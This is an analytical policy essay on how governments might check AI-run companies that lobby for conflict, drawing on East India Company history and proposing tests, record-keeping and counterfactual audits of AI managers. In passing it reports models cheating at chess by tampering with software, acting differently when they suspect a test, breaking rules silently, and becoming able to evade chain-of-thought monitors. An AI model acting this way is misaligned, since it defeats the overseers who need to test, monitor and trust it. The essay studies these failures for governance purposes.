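Investors could still start a new company in another country. In 1722 Emperor Charles VI chartered the Ostend Company in what is now Belgium, and it attracted British and Dutch merchants whom the monopolies at home shut out. Britain and the Dutch Republic couldn't abolish another ruler's company, so they put pressure on Charles. He suspended it in 1727 and gave it up in 1731 under a treaty in which Britain agreed to recognise his daughter's right to inherit his lands.

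Companies can move far more easily now, because an ordinary company's registration carries no monopoly to lose. William Dalrymple, a historian of the East India Company, told Time in 2019 that companies such as Google and Facebook "wriggle their way out of the laws of sovereign states". *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that industry is warning governments that compliance costs will drive AI development to places with looser rules. Companies have an interest in making such warnings sound convincing, but an AI-run company with few staff could move more easily than most.

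The company can't escape rules on the things it needs by registering in another country. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, wherever the seller is based. American export controls cover many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Local authorities can cut off a data centre's electricity wherever its owner is registered. If a charter or a duty to disclose letters depends on where the company is registered, the company can easily escape it by moving its registration, so a government should make it a condition of buying chips or selling to customers.

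A company can escape government control better by operating in many countries than by moving. If it has equal data centres in five countries, each government can stop only a fifth of its work, and the company can shift its most important tasks elsewhere in advance. To stop it completely, the governments would have to act together, which is difficult if one of them profits from hosting it. But a company with no customers, staff or buildings in a country usually has less to offer that country's politicians. It could still influence them through what it tells them.

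### Dalrymple's argument that the tools still exist

In a 2026 New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, Dalrymple discusses only companies run by people. He argues that technology companies are acquiring the attributes of states, as the East India Company did, and that governments can still control them. He writes that "the instruments still exist" and that governments lack only the political nerve to use them.

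In his 2019 history of the Company, quoted in The New York Times, he called modern corporations "tame beasts" compared with it, although he warned that they would resist regulation with everything they had. He now thinks that comparison was naive, mainly because armed forces have come to rely on private technology. Ukraine's army depended on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites after Russian strikes destroyed other networks in 2022, and Musk declined to enable coverage near Crimea, reportedly thwarting a naval drone operation.

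Dalrymple cites China as evidence that states can still win against companies. Regulators there stopped Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin, and later fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.75 billion. In the United States, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic has sued. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 75 large data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

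Dalrymple is probably right that governments have power over companies. Each of his examples involves something a company needs, whether investors, government customers or a building site, and an AI-run company would need most of these too. But none shows a government using that power to avoid a conflict. In Anthropic's case, as Dalrymple points out, the state was trying to remove the company's limits on violence. The Starlink case also complicates his argument, because Musk said he was worried about escalation. A company that can refuse its government may sometimes prevent a war, and full government control would remove that restraint.

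The history is also less encouraging than the conclusion he draws from it. By his count, it took 85 years, three interventions by Parliament, a famine, a bankruptcy and a huge uprising to bring the Company under control. Britain then kept the empire. The state had succeeded in its struggle with a company, but he acknowledges that this was hardly a success for Indians. It was hardly a success for anyone who wanted fewer wars, either.

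### Governments that find the company useful

All these checks work only if a government wants to use them, and governments tolerated chartered companies for centuries because the companies were useful. The VOC fought Spain and Portugal. The English Company paid the Treasury, lent it money and provided jobs for politicians' friends. In 1812 a parliamentary committee concluded that the Company's rule had on the whole benefited Indians, and the next year Parliament renewed the Company's powers. A government that needs an AI-run company for its weapons, tax revenue or economic growth will be just as tempted to leave it alone.

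A company that is useful to ministers isn't equally useful to everyone else. In 1813, merchants excluded from the East India Company's trade got Parliament to act against it, even though ministers still valued it. A government could give today's outsiders a regular chance to do the same by letting competitors, creditors and electricity customers challenge a company's licence in court whenever it came up for renewal. Ministers would then find it harder to renew the licence quietly.

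A government can also make itself less dependent on the company while the company is still small. A second supplier for each important service would let the government refuse to renew the company's contract without shutting down its offices. Dalrymple notes that China is building two satellite networks under state control so it won't have to rely on one private owner. A second supplier costs more, and a finance ministry will question paying twice for the same service.

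When ministers are reluctant to act against the company, checks that take effect automatically hold up better than those that need a decision. Ministers who like the company may never revoke its licence, but if the licence is about to lapse, they have to sign a renewal to keep it in force. They can still sign, and if they want the conflict themselves, as Hobhouse did in 1838, control over the company only helps them start it. Any restraint then has to come from those who can refuse the ministers, such as a legislature that votes on war funding.

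## Which checks that act through people would still work

The officials who ran the East India Company could lose their posts, fortunes or freedom, and colleagues or competitors could expose them. An AI system has no career, fortune or freedom to lose, but this weakens some checks much more than others. The table ranks five checks by how much of each would remain.

| Check | Historical instance | What would survive in an AI-run company |
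|---|---|---|
| Rivals and the press | William Bolts's book, 1772 | Most of it, if the rivals are in the same country |
| Recall | Lord Wellesley, 1805 | The power to correct the manager, but not the threat to a career |
| Shareholders | The dividend votes of 1766–67 | Votes, if the company has owners and they oppose the conflict |
| Staff who refuse, leak or resign | Philip Francis, 1780s | Little, because few people would know what the company was doing |
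| Prosecution | Warren Hastings, 1787–95 | Nothing against the manager, something against the people around it |

### Rivals and the press

The Company deported William Bolts, a merchant and former employee, from Bengal in 1768. In 1772 he published *Considerations on India Affairs*, which accused Company officials of using their power to monopolise trade and ruin Indian weavers. The book helped turn opinion against the Company just before Parliament passed the Regulating Act. Bolts had a grudge and later helped set up a competing company under Austrian protection, but even a biased rival can find good evidence. Critics within the Company's reach fared worse. James Hicky, who founded India's first newspaper in 1780, attacked Hastings over his wars, went to prison for libel and lost his printing type.

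Competitors want to expose a company whoever manages it, so this check should survive best. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that AI systems are unlikely to collude against people and that checks and balances will probably last. One of its reasons is that AI systems in China and America probably won't cooperate much with each other. That is a reason to worry less about a worldwide AI takeover, but not about war, because two AI-run companies that press their own governments for the same chips are also rivals. A competitor has a reason to oppose the conflict only if it would lose from it, and domestic companies may all gain from a ban on a foreign one.

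Journalists will find fewer insiders to talk to in an AI-run company, but they can still investigate it as long as public records stay open. Reporters used such records to trace the fake comments in California, and the AI-written news site's own code helped expose it.

### Recall

The directors disliked the cost of Wellesley's wars, but he kept his post until the wars began to go badly. In 1804 Holkar, a Maratha ruler who had stayed out of the previous year's fighting, routed a Company force. Lord Cornwallis replaced Wellesley in July 1805 with orders to make peace. Cornwallis died that October, and his successor, George Barlow, made peace with Holkar within months. Recalling Wellesley therefore changed the policy, though late. It hardly punished him, since he became foreign secretary in 1809.

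The owners of an AI-run company could replace its manager in an afternoon, but that may not change its policy. When Cornwallis replaced Wellesley, he was a different man with different orders. Brakel (2026) points out in *Should AIs be people too?* that developers can copy an AI system into thousands of near-identical versions with essentially the same interests. If the owners restart the same model, the new manager will therefore have essentially the same interests as the old one. Even another developer's model may continue the policy if its instructions still call for growth, or if it reads its predecessor's plans in the company's files. The owners would need to change the model and the instructions, and check the files for those plans.

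Owners would also need to want a change. The directors turned on Wellesley over debts and defeats, but owners have little reason to dismiss an AI manager whose confrontations are making money. A company with no members, of the kind Bayern described, may have nobody entitled to dismiss its AI manager.

### Shareholders

In 1765 the East India Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Its shareholders then overruled the directors and voted to raise the dividend from 6% to 10%, and later to 12.5%. Parliament capped the dividend at 10% in 1767. The shareholders had power over the directors, but they used it to demand a larger share of the proceeds of conquest.

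The chip example shows why the logic of Parliament's cap was sound. In that example, the company gets 18 from the settlement, while a war brings it either 40 or nothing, minus 0.75 in war costs. If the owners could take out no more than 20, war would be worth about 9.6 to them on average, so they would much prefer the settlement.

The cap could fail in an AI-run company because it limits what the owners receive and leaves the rest of the money in the company. A manager whose objective is growth would still expect 19.25 from war and could spend it all on chips. Taxing the company's gains from a seizure would work better because it would reduce what both the owners and the manager could expect.

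Owners may also have broader interests than the company does. An investor who held 1% of the company and 1% of everything else in state A would lose nine times as much from the war as they gained. Large pension and index funds are in roughly this position. But they seldom get a binding vote on lobbying, and at some technology companies the founders hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else.

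*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI systems act and bear liability through companies owned by humans. It notes that an owner won't naturally let an AI system use the company's assets for its private goals. The owner's self-interest would protect the owner's money, but it wouldn't protect a foreign state whose loss would make the owner richer.

### Staff who refuse, leak or resign

Philip Francis sat on the council that governed Bengal and spent six years opposing Hastings, who wounded him in a duel in 1780. Francis then went home and became a major source of information for Edmund Burke, the politician who led the case against Hastings. Like Bolts, Francis had mixed motives, since he had wanted Hastings's job.

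Refusing orders was more dangerous. In 1824 Indian soldiers at Barrackpore refused to march to the Company's war in Burma until it met their demands over transport and pay. British artillery fired on them, killing many, and the war went on.

Modern staff risk less when they protest. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon found other suppliers, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the government's.

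The chance that a secret leaks depends heavily on how many people know it. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, a secret known to 100 people has a 63% chance of leaking, compared with 3% for one known to three people. An AI-run company could keep a misleading forecast or a secret contract from almost everyone.

Some people, including technicians, outside lawyers and lobbyists, would still see part of the work. Under the American Bar Association's rules, a lawyer who knows of serious lawbreaking by a client company's officers or employees should report it to a higher authority inside the company, and to the highest if necessary. That helps little if the AI manager makes that authority's decisions.

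### Prosecution

The House of Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, two years after he left India. The House of Lords tried him from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him on every charge. His defence cost about £70,000. The Company then gave him a pension of £4,000 a year and a £50,000 loan, which offset much of that cost.

The trial did even less to punish wars. In 1774 Hastings had hired out Company troops to help the ruler of Awadh conquer the neighbouring Rohillas. The Commons rejected the charge over that war by 119 votes to 67 before the impeachment. In 1808 it also rejected charges against Wellesley. Prosecution may have frightened some officials into obedience, but it was a poor check on war even when every manager could go to prison.

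### Harari's argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks that losing the threat of prison would be dangerous, a concern he raised in response to President Milei's plan to let companies in Argentina operate without humans. His Financial Times column, which Internazionale published in Italian as *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), argues that such companies could own property, hire people, trade abroad, sue and give money to political campaigns. *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) quotes him calling legal personality "a master key" to these systems.

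Harari argues that a human chief executive wants the company to succeed and fears bankruptcy, but cares even more about staying out of prison. An AI chief executive, as Infobae summarises the argument, would not have that concern about prison. Bankruptcy would be its equivalent of death, and it would presumably do anything to avoid it. Harari cites experiments by Palisade Research, a nonprofit, in which models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were losing at chess and often cheated by tampering with the game's software. He asks readers to imagine that the game is business competition and the software is their country.

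Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company (VOC) for helping to make Amsterdam rich. Harari replies that the worst consequences fell on Jayakarta, now Jakarta, which the VOC captured and burned in 1619. The VOC built Batavia there as the capital of an empire governed for the company's shareholders. Harari warns that countries that give AI systems legal personality could likewise end up under the rule of non-human companies, which people might find even harder to rebel against.

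The point about prison is sound, but it applies only to crimes. Lobbying for sanctions, publishing a one-sided forecast and building a data centre near a hostile border are usually legal, so the threat of prison never deterred human managers from doing them. The point matters more for bribery, hacking and breaking export controls.

The claim that an AI manager would do anything to avoid bankruptcy is weaker. Cheating at chess shows that a model may break rules to reach a goal, but it doesn't show that the model fears its own end. How far an AI manager would go depends on its training and instructions, which people can change.

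Batavia is an awkward precedent for an argument about prison, because people ran the VOC, and Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who destroyed Jayakarta, later served a second term as governor-general. The case still shows how companies can endanger peace between their states. Months before the city burned, the English company's ships fought Coen's fleet and helped besiege his fort while negotiators in London were trying to make the two companies partners.

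### Fines and the liability of owners and developers

Milei's official reply to Harari, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), calls a legal framework for such companies a necessary part of the future and recalls that Harari once praised limited liability. Harari's column had already conceded that limited liability was a momentous invention. Milei's better argument is that legal recognition would make the companies easier to regulate (Buenos Aires Herald, *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*). Milei says authorities could monitor, fine, disable or dissolve them and seize their assets, according to Boykey Sidley's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026).

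Fines can work, but they have to be very large. Suppose a company can earn 8 by breaking an export rule and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. The fine must exceed 32 to deter it. If the company has only 20, it expects to lose at most 5, so the scheme is still profitable. A one-in-four risk of prison would deter many human managers, who might receive only a small bonus from the scheme. An AI manager might respond to a large fine more reliably than an overconfident person, provided the company could pay it.

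A fine can change what an AI manager does as long as the manager is trying to make money. This holds even if Brakel is right to doubt that losing money punishes an AI system as it punishes a person. His stronger objection is that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm wouldn't take itself, then let the entity fail.

Making owners and developers liable would address this. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a Harvard proposal to hold the owners and makers of AI systems responsible much as the law holds people responsible for their dogs. This would be hard to apply to AI systems that nobody owns. Owners' liability would also have to reach beyond the company's own assets to cover cases where the company can't pay for the harm it causes, and many small investors would then refuse to invest. Limiting this liability to owners who control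 the company would be fairer. Developers often have more money, but a developer that sells a model to thousands of companies can't monitor them all, and it may be based abroad.

### Whether a responsible officer would be more than a name

A government could require every AI-run company to appoint a responsible officer, a named human who is legally accountable for what the company does. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) recommends that humans control AI systems and that courts be able to read the systems' decisions, so that AI can't shield anyone from liability. The human representative promised in Argentina's bill might become such an officer.

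Left to themselves, companies will find someone who will sign anything. A 1998 review of the Channel Islands for the British government estimated that Sark's roughly 575 residents held about 15,000 company directorships. Three residents appeared to hold at least 1,600 each, more than anyone could supervise.

Stricter liability rules can work better. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a warehouse. Park had told subordinates to deal with the problem, but the Court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent it. His fine was only $250, but American courts have since jailed executives under the same doctrine. A figurehead with no power over an AI system could plead that preventing the offence was impossible, so the law would have to give the responsible executive power over the system.

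In 2018 a failed computer migration locked many customers of the British bank TSB out of their accounts. A regulator later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure a supplier was ready. The case shows that regulators can hold one person to account for relying too readily on assurances about software.

The officer would need the power to stop a payment, message or contract before it took effect. As with prior approval by a government, they could review only a few kinds of decision, because reviewing 300 messages at three minutes each would take 15 hours. If the company chooses and pays the officer, it will prefer someone who agrees with it. British financial regulators already approve senior managers before they start, which could serve as a model. The company should also have to tell the regulator why an officer left.

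An officer with these powers would be more than a figurehead. The role would also partly restore another check, because at least one insider could refuse, leak or resign. But the officer couldn't be punished for lawful lobbying, and one who shared the company's ambitions would approve it.

### Governments that no longer need people

All these checks assume that somebody outside the company can still make the government act. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) questions whether people would keep that power. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. If AI systems do the work, pay for the state through taxes on their profits and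 staff its security forces, people lose much of this leverage. Competition could bring this about without any AI system plotting against people, because companies and governments that keep relying on people may lose to those that don't.

Companies and states can make the problem worse for each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can lobby for rules that let them replace more. A state that redistributes the profits may protect people from poverty, but citizens then depend on it for income and have lost most of their economic power over it. This argument can be extended to war. A government might get its money, weapons and advice from AI-run companies and need less from the citizens who would suffer. Voters could still remove that government, but taxpayers and soldiers could no longer stop the war by withholding money or refusing to fight.

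The East India Company's wars support this extension. Indian taxes paid for most of them and Indian soldiers did most of the fighting, so British voters had little reason to object. But a government's dependence on its citizens doesn't guarantee peace. The governments that went to war in 1914 needed millions of soldiers and workers and were able to get them.

Oil-rich states are another comparison, since they can fund themselves with oil income instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. The evidence that oil income leads to war is also mixed. Income that doesn't come from citizens may free leaders to fight without making them want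 to. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in 2010 that oil income made states more aggressive mainly when they had revolutionary governments.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that existing institutions often fail people, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They consider limits on AI's influence mostly a stopgap, because companies will have reasons to evade them and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind. They still think it is possible to intervene, and their suggestions include tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how AI takes part in lobbying. They also published the argument as a position paper at a machine-learning conference, but it isn't based on any experiment or forecast.

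*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, offers the most detailed criticism. It argues that most people could lose influence, but probably not everyone. Companies' income would go to their human owners, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and they would have honest AI advisers if developers had solved the problem of making AI do what people intend. The paper therefore predicts that power would concentrate among owners, executives and officials, and suggests that a gradual process would leave time to respond.

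That criticism suggests that a complete loss of human control is less likely, but it gives little reassurance about war, because a small ruling group of this kind could easily be biased towards war in Jackson and Morelli's sense. *How to Count AIs* replies to the same worry about disempowerment that somebody will receive the returns from automation in any case, and that the remedies will be political.

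When Parliament took over India in 1858, it required the consent of both Houses before Indian revenue could pay for a campaign beyond India's borders, except in an emergency. A similar rule could require a vote before a government spent money from AI-run companies on a war. Its weakness is that a government could start the war before asking for the vote. Ministers invaded Afghanistan in November 1878 and didn't ask Parliament to let India pay until December. By then, refusing would have meant disowning an army already in the field, and Parliament agreed.

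## Which new checks become possible when the manager is an AI system

Anyone with access to an AI model can run it repeatedly on whatever documents they choose. An auditor can therefore come close to watching an AI manager handle imaginary situations before it is appointed, and to finding out whether it would have made the same decision in different circumstances. Neither check was possible with Lord Wellesley. Before he sailed for India in 1797, the people who appointed him could ask about his character and his past, but they couldn't watch him govern an imaginary India. Nor could anyone find out later whether he would still have attacked in 1803 if the Maratha armies had been farther from the Nizam's border.

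### Testing the manager before it starts

The tester needs the whole system that would run the company, including the model, its standing instructions, its tools and its stored files. The tester then gives the system invented decisions to make, including some in which the company would profit from a confrontation but its country would lose more than the company gained.

In the chip example, the company prefers war to any settlement that gives state A less than 48.1, while A as a whole should accept anything above 35. A tester could present the AI manager with progressively lower offers and note where it switches from supporting a deal to lobbying against it. A manager that switches at 48.1 counts only the company's money. At 45, war would leave the company 1.25 better off than the settlement and everyone else in A 11.25 worse off, so a manager that switches there gives other people's losses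 one ninth of the weight it gives the company's gains. Switching at 40 implies a weight of about two fifths, and switching at 35 implies equal weight. Nobody could have measured a colonial governor's bias this way. The measurement assumes that the manager believes the tester's figures and applies the same weights throughout.

Testing is worthwhile because models that look similar can behave very differently. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models acted as the purchasing assistant of an imaginary company. A regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, but those suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. Across several wordings of the rule and sizes of fine, the least compliant model chose a certified supplier 43.5% of the time and the most compliant 89.5%. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' accounts of their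 training predicted which models would comply. Anyone can download most of the twelve models, and none was among the strongest now available, so the figures may not hold for a model that could run a large company.

Deadlines reduced compliance the most. When the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small and unlikely, an employee's plea of urgency cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. An AI manager negotiating for chips would face deadlines constantly, so its test should include them.

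An AI manager that passes every test can still make serious mistakes at work. If it handles 300 test dilemmas without a mistake, the tester can be about 95% sure that it fails less than 1% of the time. A company that makes 5,000 comparable decisions a year could still get almost 50 of them wrong, and one misjudged letter to a foreign ministry might start a dispute.

The calculation also assumes that the manager behaves at work as it did in the test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that acts more cautiously when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Okamoto and colleagues tried to avoid this by putting their requests in an ordinary-looking office chat, but it's hard to be sure this works. The auditor should therefore compare the test results with what the manager does once it is in charge.

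A passing test result also goes out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) reports that developers now adjust their models almost weekly, so the auditor would need to repeat at least a short version of the test after each change to the model or its instructions.

### Keeping and reading the full record

The company would have to store everything its AI manager read, wrote, bought and signed, along with the model version and the instructions in force at the time. A copy should go to an outside custodian immediately, so that nobody can alter the record later. Unlike the letters that the East India Company's staff sent home, this record would also contain what the manager read but left out of its reports.

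An auditor could then catch a bad process behind a respectable result. Suppose the manager sends a ministry a well-sourced forecast of a rival's chip production. The record might show that it prepared five forecasts and sent the most alarming one. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) presents a test based on the same idea. It checks whether AI agents follow the rules at every step, because they can learn to produce a result that looks compliant while neglecting the rules along the way.

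The manager's explanations are useful but incomplete evidence. In the purchasing trials, the models mentioned the rule in 96% of the 6,743 purchases that broke it, so someone reading the explanations could have caught most of these. In the other 4%, about 270 purchases, they justified the choice by price, quality or delivery alone. Two of the four most compliant models had the highest share of these silent breaches, so a compliant model isn't necessarily easy to audit.

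Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct, but this check may be getting less reliable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in the safety document for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, as Gizmodo noted. OpenAI says that models of this class could escape its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to try to do so, and that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

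Astra has a "looped" design, which passes the model's calculations through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

An auditor should therefore use the written reasoning as a source of leads and rely mainly on what the manager did. A payment or a letter to a minister can still be read no matter how opaque the model becomes. The record will be too large for people to sort alone, so the auditor will need AI systems built by a developer with no stake in the company.

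### Rerunning a decision with one fact changed

Suppose an AI manager recommends lobbying for the seizure of a foreign chip factory, which its company would then run, and gives national security as the reason. An auditor can restore the same model, instructions and documents, and change only one fact, so that a competitor would run the factory instead. If the manager now recommends a settlement, the company's own gain was probably decisive. If it still recommends seizure, national security may have been the real reason, or the company may stand to gain in some other way.

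One rerun proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the manager recommends seizure in about half of 25 reruns, the true rate could be 20 percentage points higher or lower. With 400 reruns the margin shrinks to about 5 points.

In the purchasing trials, a single sentence could greatly change a model's compliance. Under a strictly worded rule with no mention of a fine, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier. When Okamoto and colleagues added that there was a small fine and that the company was unlikely to be caught, its compliance fell to 34%. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when it was told that another company had been fined. A check that takes even less effort is to ask the manager to review its decision. Most models often corrected a purchase that broke the rule when an employee asked them to double-check it, although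 GLM 4.7 Flash tended to keep purchases that broke the rule and change those that followed it.

Reruns work only while somebody still has the old model. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but a government that relied on reruns would have to require the same of every developer whose model runs a company. A rerun also tests only a single step. In a months-long negotiation, the other government would have replied differently to a different opening offer, and a rerun cannot show what those replies would have been.

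### A built-in duty to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents have a duty to obey the law, which developers could build into them. Such an agent would serve its principal only within the law and refuse illegal orders. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. A henchman would still obey many laws, but only because its principal might get caught.

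O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, starting with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. Their proposal relies on the ability of current models to read ordinary legal texts, whereas older schemes for law-abiding machines would have translated a few rules into code. In doubtful cases, an agent might predict how a court would rule, assuming that no one bribes the judge or hides evidence.

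They most favor testing whether agents obey the law before governments use them in sensitive posts. They are less sure what to require of private companies, but suggest that developers might have to disclose how reliably their agents follow the law. They also suggest letting people cancel contracts that a law-breaking agent induced them to sign, and designing chips that run only certified agents.

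Current agents don't obey the law reliably, even when they are given its text. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents innocent requests in six areas of EU law and found that supplying the text of the regulation helped but didn't ensure compliance. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to put the task ahead of American copyright law. In the purchasing trials, where employees pressured the agents, an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance by 76 percentage points, but GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7.

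Better obedience to the law could also cause problems. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns that automatic compliance would enforce rules more aggressively than legislators intended. Some participants also thought that giving duties to AI agents might draw attention away from their developers.

### Lobbying for confrontation is usually legal

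Even an AI manager that always obeyed the law would do little to reduce the risk that its company pushes its government into conflict. It would refuse to bribe a minister, hack a rival's network or export chips without a licence. It should also refuse to give an American federal agency a forecast it knew to be false, because that is generally a crime. But it could still use the legal methods that the threat of prison never deterred, such as lobbying for sanctions or submitting a one-sided forecast. It might put more effort into these because it would not make money illegally.

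Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, repeats a thought experiment by the security researcher Bruce Schneier in which someone gives an AI system all the world's laws and financial data and tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people may never notice. Kolt would prefer agents that respect a law's purpose as well as its wording, but calls it an open question whether researchers can design them.

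Kolt also warns that an AI agent with influence over the law could soften the rules that apply to it. For example, an AI-run company barred from exporting its chips could lobby to repeal the ban and then export them legally. AI's speed and scale make this worse. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI takes them so quickly and so often. One alarmist letter about a foreign rival is ordinary politics, but an AI manager could lawfully send every legislator a different one every day.

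A legislature would therefore have to create new duties for the manager. It could require any AI manager that lobbies for a measure against another state to disclose what the company would gain, what the rest of the country would lose and what settlement the other state has offered. An auditor could check these statements against the record. Companies would probably challenge the duty in American courts as a limit on political speech, though the Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules for lobbyists since 1954.

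Law-following AI might do more to prevent a war if the government uses it than if the company does. If officials relied on AI agents to plan and supply a war, agents that refused unlawful orders could stop a president from starting one without the legislature's approval. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that courts are unlikely ever to hear cases about many of the rules that bind the executive, which would leave the agent without a ruling to predict. American courts, for example, have usually declined to decide who may start a war.

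### Who would do the checking

State auditors can demand models and records by law, but they would struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay good testers. Ministers may want the conflict, so it would be safer for the auditors to report to the legislature, as America's Government Accountability Office does.

Ball would leave oversight to private bodies that the government licenses and supervises. AI developers could choose to join, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to attract developers. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar bargain. Ball wants the bodies to oversee whole firms rather than single models, which would suit an AI-run company that can change models overnight.

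The companies that most need checking are those whose own lawful lobbying is the danger. Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse would give them little reason to join a testing scheme, so the government would have to make membership a condition of something they need, such as a chip licence. It should also assign each company its tester, because a company that can choose will look for a lenient one.

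Insurers care only about losses they might have to pay. Nobody can normally sue a company for lawfully lobbying for sanctions, so a liability insurer has no reason to object. Even where insurers have to pay, they may not improve companies' conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that cyber insurance doesn't seem to have led companies to adopt better security.

Evaluators who work inside the company, as Barnett recommends for AI developers, could see decisions before they took effect. An AI-run company would have few staff for them to befriend, which might help them stay independent. Live access to the record would matter more than working on site. They would also need a legal right to stay, because otherwise the company could send them away.

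The best arrangement is probably a state auditor who answers to the legislature, has a legal right to the model and its records, and hires private testers for the technical work. The 2026 measures do not create one. Illinois's audit law and the White House accord, which six technology companies signed that September, cover only companies that develop AI, so a mining or shipping firm that rents its AI manager falls outside both. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A board committee would also be a weak check in a company whose board does whatever its AI manager recommends.

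### A table for the assessor

An assessor without an auditor's legal powers can still ask for most of the evidence below and note what the company refuses to provide. The questions are listed in the order they need to be answered.

| Question | Evidence to demand | Sign that a check is failing | Action to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI run the company? | Bank mandate, approval limits, drafts of instructions to lawyers and lobbyists | The people who approve decisions lack the time or information to refuse | Require a responsible officer who can stop payments and messages |
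| Would it gain from a conflict that costs its state? | Settlement on offer, draft licences for seized assets, loan agreements, data centre locations | The company asks the state to cover war damage, or is close to bankruptcy | Tax gains from seizures and refuse free war cover |
| Is it using lobbying or money? | Letters to officials, officials' calendars, the donors behind front groups | It answers each foreign concession with a new demand | Publish the letters and hear from firms that would lose |
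| Is it shaping what people know? | Raw data, the AI model's instructions, contracts for public campaigns | Officials need the company's own model to read its data | Buy analysis from a supplier with the opposite interest |
| Is it creating commitments abroad? | Site plans, military customers, insurance, server logs | It builds before approval, or reports incidents months late | Approve sites in stages and withhold chips for the next stage |
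| Can the state restrain the company? | Licence end dates, suppliers of chips, power and models | Ministers renew licences without review because they have no other supplier | Let licences lapse by default and pay for a second supplier |
| Can people restrain it? | The officer's refusals, reasons for past departures, owners' voting rights | Officers who refuse soon leave, or almost nobody knows what the company is doing | Have a regulator approve officers and protect staff who report wrongdoing |
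| Can an auditor check the AI manager? | Tests under its real instructions, the full record, a stored copy of the model | It behaves worse at work than in tests, or parts of the record are missing | Suspend its dealings with governments until it passes a new test |
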